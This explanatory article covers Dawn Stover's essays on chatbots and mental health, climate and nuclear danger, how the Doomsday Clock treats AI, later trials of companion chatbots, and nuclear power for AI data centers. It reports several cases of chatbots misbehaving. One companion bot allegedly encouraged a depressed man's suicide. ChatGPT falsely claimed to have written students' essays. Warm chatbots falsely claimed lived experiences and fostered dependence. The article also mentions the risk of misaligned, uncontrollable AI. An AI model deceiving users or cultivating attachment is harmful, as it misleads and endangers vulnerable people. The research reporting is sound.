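# Dawn Stover's writing on artificial intelligence, climate and nuclear risk, and the Doomsday Clock

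## Who is Dawn Stover, and what part does she have in the Doomsday Clock?

Dawn Stover is a science journalist and a contributing editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a Chicago nonprofit that publishes a magazine about man-made dangers. The magazine covers nuclear weapons, climate change and what its editors call disruptive technologies, such as artificial intelligence (AI), cyberweapons and synthetic biology. The Bulletin is best known for the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic clock on which midnight represents a global catastrophe caused by human technology. Stover writes there mainly about climate change and nuclear danger. Her few pieces on AI include a 2023 essay on chatbots.

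She started at Harper's magazine and then worked for 20 years as an editor at Popular Science, then the world's largest consumer science magazine by circulation. Her Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists author page, *Dawn Stover*, also lists five years as an adjunct instructor in New York University's science reporting program and a long run of freelance work. She has written for national and international titles such as The New York Times, Scientific American, New Scientist and Foreign Policy, and for outlets closer to her home in the Pacific Northwest, such as High Country News and The Oregonian. Her Common Dreams author page, also titled *Dawn Stover*, adds a place in the 2010 anthology Best American Science and Nature Writing and a special citation from the Knight-Risser Prize for Western Environmental Journalism. She came to AI and nuclear strategy as a magazine editor and environmental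 reporter, not as a specialist in either field.

The Science and Security Board, a panel of experts that meets on the Bulletin's behalf, sets the Doomsday Clock. Stover is not listed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Science and Security Board*, which gives the membership as of April 2024, or among the biographies printed with its latest Clock statement, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). Her own biography mentions no seat on the panel. Board members also serve as the magazine's editorial advisers, but nothing in the Board's list of duties gives the magazine's writers a say in setting the Clock. The Clock's position on AI is therefore the Board's and is not evidence of Stover's views.

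### How the Board arrives at a time

University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, started the Bulletin in 1945. (Recent statements also list Albert Einstein and J. Robert Oppenheimer as founders.) The Clock first appeared on the magazine's cover in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. The founding editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, moved the hands for the first quarter century. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, explained in The Walrus' *The Doomsday Clock* that he chose the time after talking with advisers in the field. In 1953, after both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear devices, he set it at two minutes. After he died in 1973, a board took over, and it got its present form and name in 2008. The hands have never been farther from midnight than the 17 minutes set in 1991, when the Cold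 War was over and Washington and Moscow were cutting their arsenals.

The Board had 17 members in January 2026, including physicists, climate scientists, arms control experts, a professor of medicine, a retired general and a former governor of California. It also had one computer scientist who works on AI, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, who was not on the 2024 list.

Daniel Holz, the University of Chicago physicist who chairs the panel, described its yearly process in an interview with Shapira (2026), who hosts a podcast about catastrophic risk. Members split into groups by subject and write white papers on what worries them. Then they all meet, each group presents, and the panel discusses whether the past year made things better or worse. Holz described how they set the time as "informed discussion and consensus, but there's no math involved." The panel also consults the Bulletin's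 Board of Sponsors, which includes eight Nobel laureates, and the magazine's editor-in-chief, John Mecklin, edits the statement published with the new time.

Members consider numbers such as counts of nuclear weapons and the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, according to a question-and-answer page from the Bulletin that Transcend reposted. But no formula converts those numbers into minutes, and the same page describes the Clock as "not a forecasting tool." So 85 seconds is not a probability, and it does not mean that catastrophe is twice as likely as it would be at 170. When Shapira asked for an actual probability, Holz had to give a personal estimate because none can be derived from the Clock. Holz took doom to mean the end of civilization as we know it, from any cause and over something like a century. Holz would be "shocked" if the true figure were below 20 percent and put the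 likeliest values at 30 to 40 percent, perhaps as high as 50.

### AI in the Clock statements, 2015 to 2026

The Board has moved the hands seven times since the start of 2015, always toward midnight.

| Year | New setting | Main grounds the Board gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 minutes (from 5) | Climate change; modernization of nuclear arsenals |
| 2017 | 2½ minutes | A danger it judged greater than in the two years before |
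| 2018 | 2 minutes | Nuclear risk above all, especially North Korea; climate; a breakdown in international order |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by information warfare online |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | Largely the war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course on dangers already known |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Great-power rivalry and a failure of leadership |

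AI was not the main reason for any of these moves. The timeline at the back of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2026 statement gives a short justification for each setting, and none of the twelve entries from 2015 to 2026 mentions AI. The amount of space given to AI in the body of the statements did change over those years.

At first AI took up very little of the Board's statements. In January 2016, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is still three minutes to midnight*, the Board described nuclear weapons and climate change as humanity's two most pressing existential threats, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently wreck its future. It listed AI among emerging technologies, next to biotechnology and cyber threats, and chiefly in connection with robotic weapons. TechRadar's article on the statement exaggerated this in its headline, *Scientists behind Doomsday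 Clock warn of impending Skynet future*, which refers to the rogue machine of the Terminator films, but the article itself put most of the blame on nuclear war and climate. A year later the Future of Life Institute (2017), a group that campaigns on AI risk, also went further than the Board by naming AI among the existential threats behind the new setting. The Board's own warning that year, which it quoted again in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is 2 minutes to midnight* (2018), was about "a host of emerging technologies" whose threat it considered limited for the time being. In 2018 the Board was more specific, pointing to weapons that make "kill" decisions without human supervision.

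AI also entered the statements through the Board's alarm about disinformation. By 2020 the Board was treating online information warfare as a "threat multiplier" because it weakens a society's ability to deal with other dangers. That argument did not depend on AI, but it applied to AI once programs could write fluent text and fake convincing video.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A moment of historic danger* (2024) opens its technology section with AI. The Board called the advance of generative AI (systems that produce text or images) the most significant development in that field the previous year. It took no side on whether such systems could threaten human existence, reporting that some respected experts feared they could and that others thought the idea speculative and a distraction from harms already under way. The Board singled out this dramatic advance but kept the Clock at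 90 seconds to midnight, which suggests that AI had little weight in the decision at the time.

The Board took a more definite position in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025). It called the potential for large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to be an existential threat on their own "highly speculative," but expected the dangers to grow with each new generation. It reasoned that AI can physically harm people only through a device that acts on the world or through decisions that people make about it. This is true, but it rules out fewer dangers than it seems to, because the same statement describes many such links between AI and physical harm. The Board cited reports of AI in weapons targeting in Ukraine and of an Israeli system that drew up target lists in Gaza. It also cited Russia's publicly stated plans to put AI into nuclear command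 and control, the system leaders use to order the use of nuclear weapons.

In January 2026 the Board dropped the remark about speculation and gave no view of runaway AI in its place. It wrote instead about the models' accuracy, their tendency to "hallucinate" (state falsehoods as fact), and their adoption by armed forces despite these problems. It considered logistics and planning relatively benign uses but worried about nuclear command and control, even with a human making the final decision, because that person might rely too heavily on a system nobody can inspect. It criticized the Trump administration for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. In the biology section, which has some of the most concrete material on AI, the Board described language models trained on genomes that can design new working viruses. It noted that few safeguards exist and concluded that the risk from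 misuse had risen over the year.

The opening paragraph of that statement lists "the potential threat of artificial intelligence" fourth, after nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology. But AI now comes up in almost every part of the document, and two of the Board's four headline recommendations concern it. One calls for cooperation to keep AI from helping anyone create biological threats, and the other calls for talks among the United States, Russia and China on guidelines for military AI. Holz told Shapira that the disruptive technologies category is "increasingly dominated by AI."

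### The trouble with one number

People have complained about the Clock throughout the period of Stover's writing discussed here. When the hands moved in 2015, Borenstein's Associated Press report, *Atomic Scientists* (2015), included other experts who found the Board far too gloomy. By 2026 the complaint had changed. In 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight* (2026), a writer who had watched the ceremony for a decade confessed to feeling "numb and cynical" and wondered what the point was.

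Both complaints are about tone and effect, but a more serious one is about what the Clock's time means. A nuclear exchange could end civilization in an afternoon, climate change does its damage over decades, and experts disagree about whether the worst AI outcomes can happen at all. The Board combines these risks into a single time and publishes no weights. A reader who learns that the Clock moved four seconds in 2026 cannot tell how much of the move was due to AI, or whether any of it was. Shapira, who would like the Board to publish a probability alongside the time, put the chance that nuclear war will kill half of humanity by 2050 at about 20 percent, and the chance that deaths directly attributable to climate change will reach that level at about 1 percent.

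Holz accepted that gap for direct deaths in the coming decades, but argued that the dangers interact. Drought and lost farmland could drive people from their homes and lead states to fight over what is left, and one of those wars could go nuclear. Or missiles might be launched because an AI system inside a nuclear command network "hallucinates something," which would be hard to classify as either a nuclear or an AI catastrophe. Holz is trying to write a "doomsday equation" to formalize the Board's judgment, and has found that the interaction terms matter most. Each danger taken alone yields a reasonable-sounding number, but even mild links between them change the result radically.

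That is a good reason to assess the dangers together, but not much of a reason to publish only a number of seconds, since outsiders could still examine and dispute the terms of a published model that links the dangers. Holz more or less concedes this, saying that the Board gets one number, without a probability distribution or much room for nuance, so the message has to be simple.

The simplicity is most harmful on the subject of AI. Shapira objected that the Board had never explicitly acknowledged the risk of misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. The objection is slightly too strong, because the 2024 and 2025 statements did mention existential risk from AI, though the first described it as contested and the second as speculative. Holz, who chairs the panel, granted that "we may not explicitly list it," but insisted that it is one of the reasons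 the Board talks about AI as a growing concern. Asked for a personal estimate of the chance that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI by 2050, Holz said 10 or 20 percent, with large uncertainty. Someone who had read only the 2026 statement would not guess that Holz holds this view.

Holz explained that the Board treats all the threats equally and prefers reviewing the past year to making predictions. Looking back works fairly well for nuclear weapons and climate, because everyone can observe treaties lapsing, arsenals growing and temperatures rising. A loss of control over AI would produce far fewer visible signs beforehand, so a panel that judges by the year's events is likely to notice it late.

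## What harm does she think chatbots could do, and what does she say of the industry's claims?

In *Will AI make us crazy?*, Stover (2023) mentions the danger of losing control of an AI system in her first sentence but does not discuss it further. She wrote the essay for a September 2023 issue of the Bulletin's magazine on the hype, peril and promise of AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a program that converses with people in ordinary language, ten months earlier. Stover starts from a remark by Jaron Lanier, known as the "godfather of virtual reality," who told The Guardian that spring that the real danger was people using their technology to become "mutually unintelligible." Lacking the understanding they need to survive, he said, they would "die through insanity, essentially."

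Stover complains that researchers, reporters and policymakers were putting a great deal of effort into AI safety and ethics, while few people in health care or the technology industry were asking what heavy reliance on chatbots might do to users' minds. She does not argue that the people who fear misaligned AI are wrong.

### How the argument runs

She doesn't set her case out as a chain, but it has roughly five steps, some of them her own and some borrowed.

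1. *People stop thinking and writing for themselves.* This comes from the independent philosopher Robert Hanna, who considers cheating the lesser problem that chatbots pose for schools. Hanna's worry is that students "are now simply refusing" to do their own thinking. Hanna likens handing that work to a chatbot to taking drugs for happiness instead of earning it by doing hard things.

2. *Unused minds weaken.* Here Stover speaks for herself. Refusing to think "could cause cognitive impairment," she writes, and people who no longer need to learn things or put thoughts into words might find it impossible to understand one another. She identifies this with Lanier's "insanity."

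3. *Chatbots state falsehoods with complete confidence.* She explains the mechanism herself: a chatbot learns from huge amounts of internet text of mixed quality and strings words together by probability, so a fluent answer can be false. Users typically can't see where it came from. For evidence she cites a New York Times test in which ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing all gave detailed, wrong answers about when the newspaper first reported on AI.

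4. *Machine-written answers crowd out human sources,* including the material that chatbots learned from. This is her own prediction, and she cites nobody for it.

5. *Shared facts give way, and then sanity.* This is also hers. Many Americans already cannot agree on basic facts, and AI adds fake videos and more realistic false stories. If people can no longer sort fact from fiction, that "could prove maddening. Literally."

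Part of the ending had appeared in her work five years earlier. In *Garlin Gilchrist*, Stover (2018) interviewed Gilchrist, the head of a University of Michigan center on social media responsibility, about deep fakes (digitally manipulated audio and video recordings). He feared an "information apocalypse" in which people give up trying to tell fact from fiction, and wanted a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The 2023 essay adds that such confusion could drive people mad.

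The word "crazy" in Stover's title has two meanings. Lanier describes a collective insanity in which people lose the ability to understand one another, but most of the essay's evidence concerns depression, anxiety, addiction and suicide in individuals. Stover links the two with the word "literally" but offers no evidence that confusion about facts makes people ill. A society could stop agreeing on facts while most of its members stayed in ordinary mental health, and a chatbot could harm a lonely person without ever making a false statement.

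### The evidence she had in 2023

Her figures on mental illness in the United States are alarming, but they predate ChatGPT. In a 2021 government survey, 5.5 percent of adults had had a serious mental illness in the past year, as had 11.4 percent of those aged 18 to 25. More than a fifth of adolescents had had a major depressive episode. The suicide rate rose by about 36 percent between 2000 and 2021, and more than 48,000 Americans killed themselves in 2021. Many people were therefore already unwell before they could use ChatGPT, which is a good reason for caution but not evidence that chatbots do harm.

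She then turns to social media and the US Surgeon General's May 2023 warning of a "profound risk of harm" to young people. The warning cited a study of adolescents aged 12 to 15, in which those who spent more than three hours a day on social media faced double the risk of poor mental health. Unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online, so it is uncertain which causes which, and Stover refers only to a "correlation" in the abstract she published with the essay. She also points out that the Surgeon General did not mention chatbots.

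Stover relies on a letter in Nature by David Greenfield and Shivan Bhavnani to extend her argument from social media to chatbots. They thought that a chatbot could learn a user's interests and moods, and that platforms could use that knowledge to target vulnerable people, for instance with a video in which avatars of trusted friends endorse an unhealthy diet. Their forecast is plausible, but nobody had observed the harm they described.

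Only two items in the essay deal directly with chatbots and mental health problems. Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 users of Replika, an app that offers an "AI companion." They found that distressed people without human company can become attached to a chatbot if they feel it supports them. Xie and Pentina thought such programs might be useful in therapy but could also cause addiction and damage real relationships. Fourteen interviews are enough to show that such attachment happens, but not how common it is or whether the users would have been better off without the app.

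The other item is the death of a Belgian man, called Pierre in press reports, who was depressed and anxious about climate change. For six weeks he exchanged messages with a character named Eliza on an app called Chai. The conversations grew more disturbing and turned to suicide. His wife believes he would still be alive without the chatbot's encouragement, and Stover reports this belief without asserting it herself. This is one case, and no one can know what would have happened otherwise, but it shows that a companion app could fail badly with someone in danger.

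Stover's best example of misplaced trust in chatbots appears in a passage about cheating. In May 2023, a Texas A&M professor asked ChatGPT whether it had written students' essays, a question it could not answer. The professor believed its false replies that it had written every one and gave the entire class failing grades.

### Her quarrel with the industry

Stover concedes that chatbots "generally provide reliable information." She treats this as part of the problem, since people may trust a source too much when it is usually right. Her point implies that better chatbots won't necessarily be safer, because users of a program that is wrong once in a hundred answers get much less practice at catching errors than users of one that is wrong once in five.

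She also lists real advantages of chatbots over human therapists. They are cheaper and available at any hour, and some people would rather talk to one than to a doctor. As evidence that chatbots might spot warning signs, she cites a Vanderbilt University study, but it used a machine-learning algorithm that estimated risk for hospital patients, not a chatbot. Combining the algorithm with face-to-face screening predicted suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts better than screening alone. This result supports AI as a clinical tool but has little bearing on whether anyone should confide in ChatGPT.

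Stover criticizes the industry most sharply for its vocabulary. She writes that developers "euphemistically" call chatbot falsehoods "hallucinations," when chatbots simply "make stuff up." She adds that developers do not understand why this happens, which doesn't quite fit her own account of programs that pick likely words and never learned to tell truth from lies. She credits OpenAI with warning the public about wrong answers and reports its explanation that the problem is hard to fix because a more cautious chatbot would also refuse more questions. The Science and Security Board was still warning about hallucination in 2026, so her doubts about a quick fix have held up.

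She is also unimpressed by the enthusiasm for chatbot therapy, which she found as much among health researchers as among technology companies. Start-ups focused on mental health had attracted more venture capital than those for any other medical problem. She counters with the story of Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who built the first digital therapist, also named Eliza, as a spoof in 1966 and was alarmed when people took to it, including a secretary who asked to be alone with the program. The essay closes with a prediction from Chai's makers that within two years half of all people would have "an AI best friend." She places this straight after Pierre's death and does not comment on it.

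Stover objects that the people selling and studying chatbots had given too little thought to the harm chatbots might do. She is not arguing that the technology is weaker than its makers say. She calls chatbots far more powerful than Siri or Alexa and expects them to become harder to tell apart from people.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists files Stover's 2024 interview with Lawrence Norden, an election specialist at the Brennan Center for Justice, under artificial intelligence. But the description in the Bulletin's *How to protect elections and democracy in a critical year* (2024) covers ballots, vote counting and the paper records that 99 percent of polling places now keep, and mentions no view of AI from either Stover or Norden.

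### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

Since 2023, researchers have run the kind of randomized trials that Stover lacked. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Within the chatbot group, people with a stronger desire for company tended to see the program as more humanlike, and those who did reported a bigger effect on their interactions with family and friends. Because that measure counted helpful and harmful effects alike, it shows which people were more susceptible to influence but not which were harmed.

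OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial together and registered their questions in advance, according to the companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to type or speak, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Participants who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but also less dependent on the chatbot.

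The result closest to Stover's fears is that people who used ChatGPT longer each day were lonelier after four weeks, saw less of other people and depended on it more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but they did not assign the amount of use, and someone having a bad month may well turn to a chatbot more often. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average falls in loneliness and socializing could have come from holidays or the season.

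The clearest evidence on attachment comes from a British trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted one language model's internal activity to create five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. Each of 2,028 adults, selected to match the UK census, talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first people found the warm versions more engaging, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. The gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session, yet people in the warm groups were sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

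People could go on wanting the chatbot while enjoying it less, a pattern researchers associate with dependence. Kirk and colleagues saw signs of this pattern in 23 percent of participants. They estimated one extra case for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional matters. After a month, the difference in emotional health between the warm and cold groups was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of 0.05 either way. That is strong evidence against a large benefit or harm to the average adult over that period.

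Stover thought it ironic that companies planned to cure hallucination by having humans rate and correct the machines' answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that such ratings may also be teaching models to seek attachment, because companies usually collect them after single conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Across 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, friendship-seeking behavior rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was already fairly close to the moderate level of warmth that produced the most attachment in the trial.

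Four weeks is a short time, and Stover was writing about a slow change. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for conversing with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and to use it more for companionship. At follow-up, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, which was associated with lower well-being. This fits the idea that chatbots displace human company, but the effects were small and more than half of the original group did not return. Zhang and colleagues also measured chatbot use and in-person contact at the same time, in the second survey, so having fewer people to see could equally have led people to use chatbots more.

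Whether chatbots help lonely people depends a lot on the alternative. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness better than watching YouTube and about as well as a human stranger. In another study, texting a randomly chosen human peer every day worked better than texting the AI, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. A chatbot may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise watch videos alone, but the evidence suggests it is worse than an evening with friends.

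The prediction that half of all people would have an AI best friend by about 2025 was wrong about friendship but closer on how many people would use AI for companionship. A third of the British adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. Even after weeks of conversation, participants on average saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. Use is more common among American teenagers, about three quarters of whom have tried an AI companion, according to a national survey that Zhang and colleagues cite.

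### Therapy and suicide

Chatbots designed for therapy have done fairly well in trials, at least against depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a meta-analysis, pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that depressive symptoms fell by 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Eight studies of anxiety showed essentially no change. Another meta-analysis, summarized in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, covered 18 trials and 3,477 people and found a smaller improvement in depression (0.26) and a modest one in anxiety (0.19).

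That second analysis described the benefit for depression as similar to that of face-to-face therapy, which seems generous. Most of its trials compared a chatbot with books, general information, a waiting list or no treatment, and few, if any, compared one with a human therapist. Still, the health researchers whose optimism Stover found one-sided had some basis for it.

The trials do less to answer her other question, about people who need professional help and turn to a chatbot not built to provide it. Most of the British adults who had sought company or support from AI had used general-purpose programs such as ChatGPT. Kirk and colleagues note that bereaved families have since filed lawsuits over the deaths of young users, so Pierre's death no longer looks isolated. The lawsuits are allegations, though, and there are also reports of chatbots easing suicidal thoughts. Trials can't settle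 the matter, because a few thousand carefully monitored volunteers are too few to reveal a rare effect on suicide, even one that would mean many deaths among hundreds of millions of users.

### Thinking and shared facts

The trials of chatbot companionship and therapy measured mood, loneliness and attachment. They did not test whether people who rely on chatbots reason or write less well, so they neither support nor undermine Hanna's worry about students or Stover's about cognitive impairment. They also did not test her prediction that machine text will crowd out human sources.

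The British trial found that chatbots had a small effect on people's beliefs. Its warm chatbots expressed simulated emotions and falsely claimed to have lived through things. After a month, people who had talked to them believed more strongly than the other participants that AI systems are conscious, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale. A single conversation had no such effect. Kirk and colleagues thus showed that repeated exposure to a confident, friendly program can shift what people think is true. This is the sort of influence Stover had in mind, though the shift they measured is very far from a population that can no longer understand itself.

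## How does she relate AI to climate change and nuclear danger?

Stover compared climate change with nuclear war in a 2015 column and with COVID-19 in two 2020 columns, none of which mentioned AI. The closest she comes to ranking AI against nuclear war is a phrase in her 2023 essay on chatbots, where she reports other people's opinion. But AI's demand for electricity has since connected AI to both of her main subjects, because technology companies want nuclear reactors to supply that electricity.

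### Two bombs and two degrees

When the Board moved the Clock in January 2015, partly because of climate change, some people objected that a warming climate was much less dangerous than nuclear war because it could be reversed. Stover (2015), in *Climate change*, replied that it can't be reversed on any timescale that matters to people now alive. Even if emissions stopped overnight, greenhouse gases in the air would take many centuries to return to preindustrial levels. She quotes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific assessment body, which calls much of the change "largely irreversible on human time scales." She thinks the belief that people can fix the climate later, after more pressing business, may be the biggest obstacle to slowing the warming.

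She also points out that nuclear war may never happen, whereas climate change is already under way and the only question is how bad it will get. Even if countries keep warming to little more than 2 degrees Celsius, she expects conditions like those of about three million years ago, when the sea was some 25 meters higher and most of what is now North American forest was grassland and savanna.

After all this the column ends on encouragement: "we stopped at two nuclear bombs. We can stop at two degrees."

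The comparison works as an answer to defeatism, which Stover considers as harmful to climate action as unrealistic optimism. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. An article in The Nation attributes some of that restraint to horror at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but adds that arsenals grew and the weapons spread to more countries even while governments were signing treaties to limit them. Burning fossil fuels is more like building nuclear weapons than using them, since it goes on every day and many governments and companies think it serves their interests.

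The analogy has other weaknesses. A leader who decides against a nuclear attack simply doesn't order one, but holding warming to two degrees means replacing most of the world's energy system. Everyone would have known if a third bomb had been used and which government had used it, while no single ton of carbon dioxide takes the world past two degrees. Stover herself says that the world will be much harsher even if warming stops at two degrees.

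Her physics needs a correction too. She cites a survey in Southeast Florida in which fewer than one in four people "understood" that temperatures would continue to rise if humans stopped emitting carbon dioxide tomorrow. *Global Warming*, an article on Skeptical Science, a website that answers common errors about climate, treats a belief close to hers as the error. It draws on a 2013 paper by Damon Matthews and Susan Solomon, who attributed the inertia in warming to the human economy rather than the physics of the climate. They argue that warming that has already happened will last, but that the amount of further warming depends on future emissions.

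Stover does quote two scientists who made the same point in 2010, though she thinks it is about as helpful as telling obese people to stop eating. She also notes that burning fossil fuels releases particles that reflect sunlight, so a sudden halt would remove some cooling. This complicates the answer to the survey question but doesn't make her answer correct. Her conclusion still holds, and if anything is stronger, because cutting emissions does more good when less warming is already locked in.

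Ten years later there was little sign of the restraint she had hoped for. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025), emissions were still rising, and global temperature and sea level had passed previous records. The Board called the growth of solar and wind power impressive but insufficient.

### What COVID-19 could teach about the climate

*How Science Denial In High Places Accelerates Both COVID-19 and Climate Change* (Stover, 2020) opens at a nursing home in Washington state, where a spokesman said some residents had gone from no symptoms to death within hours. Stover thought the climate might behave the same way. Glaciers, ecosystems and weather patterns could reach a tipping point, beyond which they collapse suddenly instead of changing gradually.

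Most of the column is about the Trump administration, which she accuses of handling the virus the way it had handled climate change. She describes six habits: playing down the danger, sidelining experts, delaying, making the issue political, blaming others and ignoring physical reality. As an example of delay, she reports that Trump asked Congress for $2.5 billion to fight the outbreak, half of it diverted from other programs, and that Congress authorized $8.3 billion. She adds that economists generally agree that delay makes both problems far more expensive to deal with.

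This political parallel is the stronger half of the column. In both cases scientists gave warning before most people could see the damage, and waiting made the problem harder. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020) drew a similar lesson that month in *Coronavirus and climate*, writing that planning for unlikely but very damaging worst cases "is looking pretty smart right now." But the parallel is imperfect. Stover reports that experts interviewed by E&E News thought playing down the virus might work less well than playing down climate change, because the virus immediately affected lives and the financial sector. A president who is wrong about the climate may be long out of office before the worst of the damage.

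The nursing home comparison combines suddenness and irreversibility, which don't always occur together. A patient's death is both sudden and irreversible. The West Antarctic ice sheet, which Stover described in 2015 as already in unstoppable decline, could pass a point of no return and still take centuries to melt. That would be a disaster, but it would not look like one from year to year, and people who have learned to expect a sudden collapse may mistake a slow one for good news.

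In *Heal the Earth*, written six weeks later for Earth Day, Stover (2020) borrowed the pandemic slogan and called on governments to "flatten" the curves of climate change, population and consumption. The first graphs of COVID-19 cases had reminded her of the rise in global temperature. She argued that individual responsibility was not enough for either problem, because only governments can set the taxes, rules and subsidies that would bring emissions down quickly.

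The word "flatten" can mislead, though, because carbon dioxide accumulates. In an epidemic, falling daily cases are a sign of success, and the outbreak ends when infections stop. Emissions that fall each year still add carbon dioxide to the air, so the temperature keeps rising until emissions reach roughly zero, and then it stays high. Stover does state the right target, net zero, but a reader who remembered only the slogan might think that steady emissions were enough. In *Further perspectives on pandemics and climate change*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, rasmus (2020) preferred to look for what the two crises had in common rather than stress analogies. He named the value of scientific knowledge and the need for collaboration, which are more modest claims than Stover's and harder to fault.

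### Nuclear power for data centers

In *Heal the Earth*, Stover also made an argument about energy using I = PAT, a formula from around 1970 in which human impact on the environment is the product of population, affluence and technology. Better technology can lower the impact, but the gain may disappear if people consume more. She observed that more renewable energy had so far not reduced the use of fossil fuels. In 2015 she had similarly complained that growth in fossil fuel consumption over the previous decade had dwarfed the development of low-carbon energy.

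Her observation suggests a sensible test for technology companies' agreements to buy nuclear power for data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, though she was not writing about them. A reactor helps the climate if it replaces fossil fuels, or at least keeps them from meeting new demand, but it helps much less if a company takes over clean electricity that someone else was using.

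Stover may have written about these agreements. The Bulletin published an article called "AI goes nuclear" in December 2024, but Kearney (2024) lists it without an author in *Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire*, a blog of links to nuclear news. That listing is not enough evidence to credit Stover with a view on AI's use of electricity. Other people have argued against the deals under their own names.

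Molly Langabeer and M.V. Ramana object to the cost of small modular reactors in *Data centers powered by next-gen nuclear?* (2026), their analysis for the Bulletin, reposted by nuclear-news. These reactors have a lower output than conventional ones, and developers hope to build them largely in factories. Estimates suggest that each unit of their electricity would cost far more than one from solar or wind. Langabeer and Ramana point out that Amazon could decline to buy the power if it proved too expensive, and that Google's agreement with the reactor developer Kairos Power has no published purchase terms. They also warn that loan guarantees encourage excessively risky projects, because the companies that get them don't bear the full cost of failure.

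AI companies hope to get between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028, according to the AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). Developing a nuclear plant often takes ten to twenty years, and a large conventional reactor produces at most about one gigawatt. Even 5 gigawatts would require five large reactors within about three years of the report's publication.

**Safety and waste.** The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, also contends that the push for speed is undermining nuclear regulation. An opinion article in Scientific American objects that the United States has still not solved the problem of radioactive waste. One of its examples is Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where Constellation Energy plans to restart a closed reactor to supply Microsoft. (It is not the reactor that partially melted down in 1979.)

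Some small reactors raise proliferation concerns because they need uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactors now running use fuel at about 5 percent or less. The more enriched the fuel, the less work it takes to turn it into bomb material. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reported that a declassified document nearly 50 years old reinforces these concerns and shows the need for an international review of such reactors.

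These objections are strongest against the deals for small modular reactors, about which the companies have also made their largest promises. Restarting an old reactor takes much less time than developing a new one and doesn't require the more highly enriched fuel. It does add waste, but at a site that already has some.

### What the deals had delivered by late 2026

In *Will data centres go nuclear?*, Green (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centers used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024 and could use 3 percent by 2030. In the agency's main scenario, published in 2025, renewables supply nearly half of that growth and new nuclear plants almost none. By 2035, nuclear provides 20 of the 320 gigawatts of capacity added for data centers, or about 6 percent. Green, a critic of nuclear power, thinks even this is optimistic, since more than 80 percent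 of the 20 gigawatts would come from small modular reactors in the United States and China.

The 6 percent figure somewhat understates nuclear's contribution because it measures capacity, which is how much the plants can produce at full power. A reactor runs at or near full power most of the time, while a solar farm produces nothing at night, so a gigawatt of nuclear capacity yields several times as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of solar. The 2030 figure is harder for supporters of the deals to explain away, because it is almost zero whether measured by capacity or by electricity produced.

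The demand is more concentrated in the United States. The MIT Energy Initiative estimates that data centers there used more than 4 percent of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use 9 percent by 2030 (Zaremba, 2026, *The Race to Power AI Is Reviving America's Nuclear Ambitions*). Zaremba reports that no small modular reactor was operating commercially in the country in August 2026, so none of the American deals for such reactors had yet supplied a data center.

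Four start-ups brought very small reactors to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, by a government deadline of July 4, 2026. Luongo (2026), in *The Microreactor Miracle Meets a Morphing AI-Nuclear Future*, calls this impressive but says the reactors are years from deployment. Hale (2026), in *Three dormant US nuclear reactors are being restarted*, reports that by October work was also under way to restart three closed American reactors for AI data centers.

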